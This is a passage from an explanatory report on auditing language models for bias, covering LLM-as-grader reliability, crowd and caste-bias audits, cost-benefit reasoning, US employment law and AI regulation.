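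The order of the answers caused even more trouble. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the graders reversed their verdict 55.4% of the time, which means many of them were responding more to position than to content. The graders were fairly small models from 2024, and current models may be more consistent.

A testing model's preference for replies from related models would not have distorted OpenAI's comparison of replies to users with different names, because the same model wrote both replies. It would matter if a company used its own model to show that its chatbot was less biased than a competitor's.

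Shared blind spots are a more serious problem for the name study. If GPT-4o and the model it grades learned the same stereotype from similar text, GPT-4o may rate a stereotyped reply as normal. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Better graders may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be ones that the models they grade also make.

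### Checking the graders

Auditors can check a grader's scores against human labels for a sample of the same replies. *AccessEval* (2025), a test of bias against disabled people, found correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between three graders' scores and human ones. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a grader's scores also rose and fell with people's, but people used a narrower range. They saw more bias than the grader did in replies it scored low, and slightly less in replies it scored high. A correlation would not reveal this difference, which would affect any count of replies above a cut-off. With a suitable random sample, auditors can correct the totals statistically, as with the police recordings.

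Stereotypes are so rare, however, that a random sample of ordinary size would contain too few to measure recall. Auditors would need to add replies from tasks where stereotypes are more common, such as storytelling. Human raters are also an imperfect standard because they have their own biases and often disagree, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes.

Using several graders helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. If the average correlation between two graders' errors is φ, then k graders provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

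effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent graders, and adding more of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. On the main test, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another test, the majority scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%. All nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent graders would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

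Some of these shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings of sentences that people also disagreed about. Even so, agreement among nine graders is much weaker evidence than it looks. A balanced panel can still cancel out family preferences. When Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced one, the choice of members changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

Auditors can also publish the cases on which people and graders disagree, so that others can judge the disputed replies for themselves. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests for social bias over several turns of conversation, reports moderate agreement between its human raters and its grader. The raters then reviewed the disputed cases, this time with the grader's label and explanation, and accepted many of the labels. The grader may have noticed something they had missed, or its explanation may have persuaded them, as biased recommendations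 persuaded people in the hiring experiment. The paper sensibly does not count this second round as independent agreement.

### What a crowd saw in 506 cases

Graders can apply a definition of bias, but somebody has to decide which biases matter. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American adults that question in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, published in November.

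The researchers began with an official survey of how Americans spend their time. GPT-5.4 turned the activities in the survey into everyday choices, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. It then made each choice while playing 20 invented people from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or politics. The researchers kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while all the characters in the other political groups did. Non-binary characters repeatedly chose privacy, and all 20 made their own name tag when they could have taken a printed one.

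The total doesn't show how common such bias is, because the researchers looked for it and discarded scenarios without a difference. They allowed up to four attempts at each of 804 pairings of an activity with a type of group, so chance alone could have produced as many as 150 cases. Most are probably real, however, because when two other models played the same characters in 306 of the cases, the groups came out in the same order more than 92% of the time.

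Participants saw two cases at a time and chose which more urgently needed review. They made the same choice as one another 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Across 8,010 choices, though, they tended to prioritize high-stakes decisions and cases where every member of a group did the same thing. The size of the gap between groups affected their choices only for politics.

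The crowd interpreted the gaps that the automated test had found, but it found no new ones because the test had produced all the cases. In a scenario about a fishing tournament, one participant objected that the model made Native Americans seem less sociable than Hispanic people. Measuring only the size of the gap would not distinguish this case from others with an equally large gap.

Participants also overlooked stereotypes they believed. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren at a stranger's approach, one participant complained that women came across as fearful, and another thought it realistic. A third rejected a result because it showed men calling a child's caregiver more often than women did. The name-tag case ranked 276th of 306, although the groups differed sharply, and non-binary people might have ranked it very differently. The participants were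 paid online workers, mostly white, and Alexander and colleagues recommend deliberately including the communities that the cases portray.

### Caste, which the larger audits left out

An audit of any size can find only the biases it tests for. Neither the 1.9 billion data points nor the atlas included caste, the hereditary ranking that still governs most marriages in India. *Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tested for caste bias in matchmaking advice. Some of the researchers have lived in caste-based societies, but they ran the audit as an ordinary swap test rather than a community project.

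Researchers took 200 real profiles from Shaadi.com, an Indian matrimonial site, and varied each one across five castes and five income levels. Five models rated the profiles from 1 to 10 from the viewpoint of a young person of a stated caste from a traditional family. GPT-5-nano, answering for a man from the highest caste group, the Brahmins, rated the social acceptance of Dalit women (Dalits were once called "untouchable") 3.3 points below that of Brahmin women. Moving from the highest income to the lowest reduced a candidate's rating by only about 0.3 points. BharatGPT, a model made for India, also rated Dalits lower.

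Because the researchers knew about caste, they included a test that a general audit would probably have left out. Classical Hindu texts tolerated marriages between a higher-caste man and a lower-caste woman but condemned the reverse. GPT and Gemini rated the tolerated kind higher, Gemini by up to 0.64 points.

Part of the gap may reflect accurate prediction. The models were told to judge what a traditional family would accept, and only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines in a 2012 survey. The ratings become harmful if a site uses them to decide whose profile people see. A site's owner might tell the model to ignore caste, but this only partly worked. With Llama 4 answering for men, the gap between same-caste and cross-caste ratings fell from 1.61 points to 1.08. With BharatGPT answering for men, it did not shrink. The instruction also conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which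 still told the models to take a traditional view.

### Letting users define failure

Users can also set the standard themselves. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, built a browser tool that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation, say what they wanted from it and report how it went. In a two-week pilot, 26 students rated their satisfaction 4.19 out of 5 on average, but reported that 23.1% of their tasks failed. Longer conversations failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges, though a grader reading only the transcript might have taken their length as a sign of interest.

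The pilot was small and did not compare groups, and the students chose which conversations to submit. A community could use the same tool to find out whether ChatGPT fails its members more often than it fails other people. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 23% and 33% would take about 310 conversations from each group, or more if the same people submitted several.

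## How harms and benefits are weighed against each other

Students may be better off using ChatGPT even if it fails on 23% of their tasks, depending on how much the failures harm them and what they would have done otherwise. Some people weigh harms and benefits by adding up all the expected gains and losses, some ask whether the model does better than people would without it, and others hold that certain harms make a system unacceptable however much good it does. These approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence, and the law uses all three.

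### Adding up gains and losses

Economists and utilitarian philosophers usually favour adding up. In its simplest form, the calculation is

net benefit = N × (G − L)

where N is the number of people affected, G is their average gain and L is their average loss. Both must be in the same unit and measured against what would have happened without the system. Defenders of this approach point out that refusing a system can also hurt people. A clinic that rejects a useful tool for fear of bias may harm patients too, although none of them will know to complain.

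In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an adjusted effect of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a 95% range from 13 fewer to one more. The language model cost about $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If the central estimate is right, the clinics paid about $8 in model costs for each failure averted. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that averting a failure is worth $100.

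| Effect per 1,000 patients | Model cost per failure averted | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fewer failures | $3.08 | $1,260 |
| 5 fewer | $8 | $460 |
| 1 fewer | $40 | $60 |
| No difference | None averted | −$40 |
| 1 more | None averted | −$140 |

The cost per failure averted rises without limit as the effect approaches zero and is meaningless once the effect reaches zero, so the $8 figure is misleading without the range. Net benefit can still be calculated when the effect is zero, but someone must put a price on a treatment failure.

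The trial did not show that the tool reduces failures. At face value, though, the range implies roughly a nine in ten chance of at least some reduction, and a manager weighing expected gains doesn't need 95% certainty to spend four cents. That is a reasonable argument for using a cheap tool that a clinic can switch off, but it depends on the statistical adjustment, since the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

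The four-cent figure also covers only the model. If software, training and support brought the total to $1 per patient, each failure averted would cost $200 on the central estimate. But spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25). If that saving is real, it would more than cover the model's fee even if nobody's health improved. However, Agweyu and colleagues decided on this analysis after the trial, and they caution that the full cost of ownership could change this conclusion.

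The simple formula lets a gain for one person make up for a loss to another. To give more weight to people who are worse off, an analyst can calculate each group separately, multiply by a weight w, and add the results:

net benefit = sum over groups of w × N × (G − L)

Suppose a tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients among the 9,000 who speak a clinic's main language, but causes ten extra failures among the 1,000 who don't. It prevents 45 failures and causes ten, a net gain of 35. If failures in the smaller group count three times as much, the gain falls to 15, and at any weight above 4.5 the tool does more harm than good. The British Treasury's Green Book, a guide to appraising public spending, has based such weights on income, dividing the median income by the person's own and raising the result to the power 1.3. A pound then counts about 2.5 times as much for someone on half the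 median income as for someone on the median.

The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up harms and benefits across people treats them as if they were one person. The ten patients with extra failures do not benefit from the sparing of the other 45, whatever weights are used. In practice, analysts also tend to count whatever is easy to measure. In Swindon, the council could count the hours that social workers saved, but not the needs they may have missed in a shorter conversation.

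### Comparing the model with people

A model that discriminates may still discriminate less than the people who do the job now. Sendhil Mullainathan, who ran the 2004 résumé experiment with Marianne Bertrand, argued in a 2019 essay in the *New York Times* that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Researchers can test a program thousands of times and then change it, whereas a recruiter may not know why she preferred one applicant. In a 2018 study of American bail decisions, he, Jon Kleinberg and others simulated replacing judges' predictions with an algorithm's. They estimated that the switch could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, while reducing racial disparities.

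Models can also do worse than the humans they are compared with. In the interview trial in the Philippines, AI interviews led to more job offers and fewer reports of gender discrimination than interviews by humans. But human therapists gave appropriate replies to people in crisis far more often than the tested chatbots did.

Abaluck and colleagues used the plans that Nigerian health workers wrote before seeing the model's advice as their baseline, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison. However, a worker who expects advice may take less care over the first plan, which would make the model look more useful than it is. A trial that gives some workers no access to the model avoids this problem.

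Using current practice as the baseline can set the standard too low. A council might find that Gemma's summaries are fairer than those written by its overworked staff, but Llama 3's might be fairer still. Almost any tool also looks good compared with a poor service, so people who already get the worst care could end up the least protected from harm.

Hiring methods with the same average error rate can also do different amounts of harm, which a comparison of those rates would not show. If many employers share one model, its mistakes can lead all of them to reject the same suitable applicants, whereas separate recruiters' mistakes are more likely to affect different people.

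The baseline can also change once people start relying on a model. Agweyu and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. After the doctors began using AI routinely, they found such growths in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4%. Something else may have changed at those hospitals, but if the doctors did lose skill, comparing the AI with their later unaided performance would overstate its benefit.

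### Harms that no gain can offset

Many people believe that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over collective goals. Under Judge McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants, for example, canceling grants because of race or viewpoint would have been unlawful even if the labels had been more accurate or the savings larger.

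The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI whatever their benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the bans, from 2 December 2026, to systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company can't defend such a system by showing that it benefits users more than it harms victims.

Legislators still weighed interests when they wrote the rule. They explained that the bans restrict free expression and business, but argued that the restriction is proportionate. The ban covers a general image generator that was not made to produce the images in question only if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. With enough users, any general model will occasionally produce something terrible, so a rule that allowed no such outputs would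 ban every general model.

Critics of limits argue that choosing an acceptable risk brings back the trade-offs that limits were meant to avoid. That is true, but a limit that legislators set in advance is harder to manipulate than a calculation by a company that profits from the result.

Limits can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Suppose a tool cuts diagnostic errors from 50% to 30% in one group and from 50% to 40% in another. A rule against any difference in error rates would forbid the tool, leaving both groups worse off than they would be with it. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It is a strong argument against forbidding every disparity, but it doesn't apply to a system that makes one group worse off than before.

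### Connecticut v. Teal

American employment law limits how far an employer can offset one person's loss with another's gain. The leading case is *Connecticut v. Teal*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1982. A Connecticut state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor jobs to pass a written test before it would consider them further.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio of Black to White rate |
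|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The test failed the four-fifths rule, but the agency then promoted Black candidates at a higher overall rate than White ones. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees who had failed the test sued. Connecticut replied that the overall promotion results, its "bottom line", were fair.

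The court rejected this defence by five votes to four. It held that the law protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black candidates did not help those whom the test had excluded. Connecticut therefore had to show that the test was related to the job, whatever the final promotion results, but the ruling did not make the test itself illegal.

Justice Lewis Powell objected that claims about unequal results always rest on group statistics, so a court should not ignore those statistics when they favour the employer. The majority did rely on a group figure to find that the test was a barrier, but its position is still coherent because group statistics can reveal a barrier that harms individuals.

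An employer therefore can't excuse a biased résumé screen by pointing to a diverse set of final hires. The ruling fits a model that rejects everyone below a certain score, but it fits less well if a recruiter weighs the score with other information in one overall judgment. Powell predicted that employers might combine tests with other factors, and a 1991 law lets courts treat a process as a single practice if nobody can separate its parts. As a result, a language model that processes everything at once may be harder to challenge than a written test.

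### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

If applicants show that a practice has an adverse impact by race or sex, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicants can win if they identify another practice that would serve the employer's needs with less adverse impact and the employer refuses to adopt it. Lawyers call such a practice a less discriminatory alternative.

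With a language model, the search could involve trying different models, instructions and pass marks on the same applications. Suppose an employer tests three set-ups and later learns how well the applicants performed.

| Set-up | Recommended applicants who do the job well | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model and instructions | 71% | 0.72 |
| Same model with a detailed job description | 70% | 0.88 |
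| Different model | 60% | 0.95 |

The second set-up is a plausible less discriminatory alternative, because it loses almost no accuracy and passes the four-fifths rule. The third has the best impact ratio, but the employer could argue that it selects much weaker staff.

Applicants can rarely run such tests, because the employer or vendor controls the software and data. Emily Black, Pauline Kim and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that developers should therefore have a duty to search for less discriminatory models. Many models can be about equally accurate but affect groups differently, so keeping the first one that works may create a needless disparity. A search costs money, and disparities may reappear with new applicants, but trying a few more prompts costs little for an employer with thousands of applications.

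The employer can't add points to one group's scores, because the 1991 law forbids adjusting scores or pass marks by race or sex. It should also finish searching before it makes real decisions. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had unlawfully thrown out a firefighters' promotion test because of the racial pattern in its results.

These rules don't protect every applicant equally. In age cases such as the one against Workday, the employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age and doesn't have to use the least discriminatory method. The 2025 executive order also directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal results. It could not repeal the statute, however, and applicants can still sue.

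### What organisations must assess

Lawmakers increasingly want organisations to examine AI systems before anyone sues over them. Most of the resulting rules cover harms but not benefits.

| Rule | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Assess risks to fundamental rights | Due to apply from December 2027 | Not required |
| US federal memo M-25-21 | Test, assess and monitor high-impact AI | Agencies' deadline passed in April 2026 | Agencies must describe them |
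| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, records and human review | Covers decisions from January 2027 | Not required |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit of hiring tools | In force | Not required |

*Article 27* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess most kinds of high-risk system before first using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, and the specific harms it could cause those groups. They must also explain how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. The duty also covers organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't cover ordinary private employers, even though the Act treats hiring systems as high-risk.

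A hospital could complete this assessment without evidence that its system helps patients. A court may still consider benefits, since a public body that restricts someone's rights generally has to show that the restriction serves a legitimate aim and is necessary.

European legislators postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities with older systems have until August 2030. One reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They published one standard in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues that the changes mainly gave the EU more time.

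The US federal rules come closest to weighing harms against benefits. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact and keep monitoring it. They had a year to document this. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but the agency must publish the waiver. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, says the impact assessment must cover the system's purpose and benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on society and its costs.

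Agencies assess their own systems, and they weigh expected benefits rather than measured ones. They also decide which systems count as high-impact. Veterans Affairs did not classify its chatbots as high-impact, so the requirements did not apply to them.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required organisations to assess high-risk systems and state their benefits as well as their risks, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The replacement drops the impact assessments, the risk-management programmes and the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. It still covers a wide range of software, since the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines the technology to include programs that use personal data to produce scores, rankings or recommendations. The governor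 signed the new law on 14 May, and its remaining duties centre on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026).

Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another year to comply and for a published estimate of the rules' cost to businesses. Estimating the costs is sensible, but a full calculation would also include what people gain when a reviewer corrects a wrong decision about them.

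In New York City, Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex and race, but not by age or disability. Employers don't have to show that their tools find good workers, or even meet a minimum ratio. A tool that chose applicants at random would probably pass the audit with excellent ratios. Enforcement has also been weak. When the state comptroller's auditors checked 32 companies that the city had already reviewed, they found at least 17 possible violations, while the city had found one.

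### Why no model can be certified fair for every use

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can certify once and for all that a language model is fair. Such a guarantee would make it easier for an employer or hospital to weigh a model's harms against its benefits.

One traditional approach to fairness is to keep sensitive facts such as gender or nationality out of a program's input. A bank can do this by deleting a column from a spreadsheet, but ordinary writing is full of these facts, and models can also infer a writer's age, location and gender from the text. Deleting every clue would destroy much of the text's meaning, and in languages such as Spanish, which give nouns a gender, it might require new vocabulary.

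Measures that compare groups depend on who the users are. Suppose a model recommends everyone with a degree. In one town, half of each group has a degree, so the impact ratio is 1. In another, 60% of one group and 30% of the other have one, so the same model has a ratio of 0.5. A general-purpose model serves many populations and tasks, and even the right target can be unclear. If someone asks for pictures of chief executives, the model could show equal numbers of men and women or match the real proportions.

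Fairness to users can also conflict with fairness to other people. A model that explains how to roast coffee may serve its users well while sending no readers to the websites that supplied the information.

Anthis and colleagues conclude that developers and users should pursue fairness in particular uses and involve the people affected. General testing is still useful. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate audits of the company that makes a model, the model itself and each application built on it, with each audit informing the others. For example, a developer could report that its model tends to favour certain names, so that an employer knows to check for this with its own applicants.

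The same argument applies to benefits. A language model that improves clinicians' notes in Nairobi may be useless for choosing which grants to cancel, so a developer can't certify that its model does more good than harm in general.

### Why incident counts cannot settle the balance

Public databases of AI incidents might seem to offer a more direct answer, since they record harm in actual use. But the number of reports depends on much more than how dangerous a system is:

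reports = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose two chatbots have the following records.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 100 million |
| Harm per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| People harmed | 100 | 100 |
| Share reported | 10% | 50% |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 50 |

A chatbot can have five times as many reported incidents as another and still be 100 times safer per use, if people use it 500 times as much. It may also have more reported incidents because journalists pay more attention to famous products. Someone who sees only the incident database can't tell whether heavier use or press attention explains the difference, because the company holds the usage figures and nobody knows how many harms went unreported.

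American aviation investigators can publish accident rates because operators must report accidents and investigators know roughly how many hours aircraft fly. An AI company could publish how often its models are used, but a biased rejection is much harder to notice than a crash. Staff who do notice an AI error may also have no proper place to record it, as at Veterans Affairs.

Incident databases also leave out benefits, because a person who felt better after talking to a chatbot has no reason to file a report. Even a perfect count of the people a chatbot harmed would need to be compared with the number it helped. The databases are still useful for discovering kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for. One well-documented case can justify an investigation, just as one report of an unexpected side effect can justify investigating a drug.

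### Whether researchers pay too much attention to harm

Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues, including Mullainathan, argue that their field, the study of AI and fairness, has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected ways to make health care fairer. *NEJM AI* published their 2023 paper, *Using large language models to promote health equity*, in 2025.

To measure the imbalance, they searched for papers on language models from January 2018 to October 2023 and found 27,019. Of these, 2,016 used a word such as "fairness", "bias" or "justice" in the title or abstract. Three of the researchers read the titles and abstracts of a random 100 and judged 40 to be about equity. Only six of those 40 (15%) were about using language models to increase it.

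With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 7% to 29%, which is still a clear minority. The choice of words may have exaggerated the imbalance, because a paper on translating medical leaflets could help disadvantaged patients without using any of those words. The papers also predate most of the large trials of language models. A low share doesn't by itself show that researchers study harm too much, since that depends on how much harm there is to find.

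Pierson and colleagues give better reasons when they describe what language models could do. Models could find biased wording in medical notes, such as doctors' doubts about Black patients' honesty. They could extract facts about housing or insurance from records so that researchers can measure unequal care, and explain medical information to people who can't afford a doctor. The search for racial covenants in old deeds shows that such work can succeed outside medicine. Someone first had to decide that those deeds were a problem worth solving, and making a hiring model slightly fairer would not have led anyone to that project.

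Critics reply that people often assume the benefits before anyone has shown that a system works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji, Andrew Selbst and colleagues argue that debates about AI ethics tend to take for granted that a product does what its seller claims, when many products fail at their basic task. *Can AI Close the Global Health Gap*, a report on an analysis in *Nature Health*, warns that without stronger evidence and safeguards, language models could entrench health inequities.

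The Kenyan trial supports the critics on this point. Its designers hoped the tool would halve treatment failures, but the result ruled out an effect that large. The trial was also the kind of study Pierson and colleagues want more of, because it tested whether a cheap tool could improve care where doctors are scarce. A study that looked only for bias in the model's advice would not have shown that better notes did little for patients' recovery.

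Pierson and colleagues describe language models as a supplement to existing care, and say that medical chatbots need testing on real questions from underserved patients, in several languages, to establish their benefits. They also argue that companies have little commercial reason to build tools for people who can't pay much, so governments should encourage such work through research grants and purchasing. For example, a health ministry could pay for a chatbot in stages and release the later payments only if a trial shows that it helps the intended patients.
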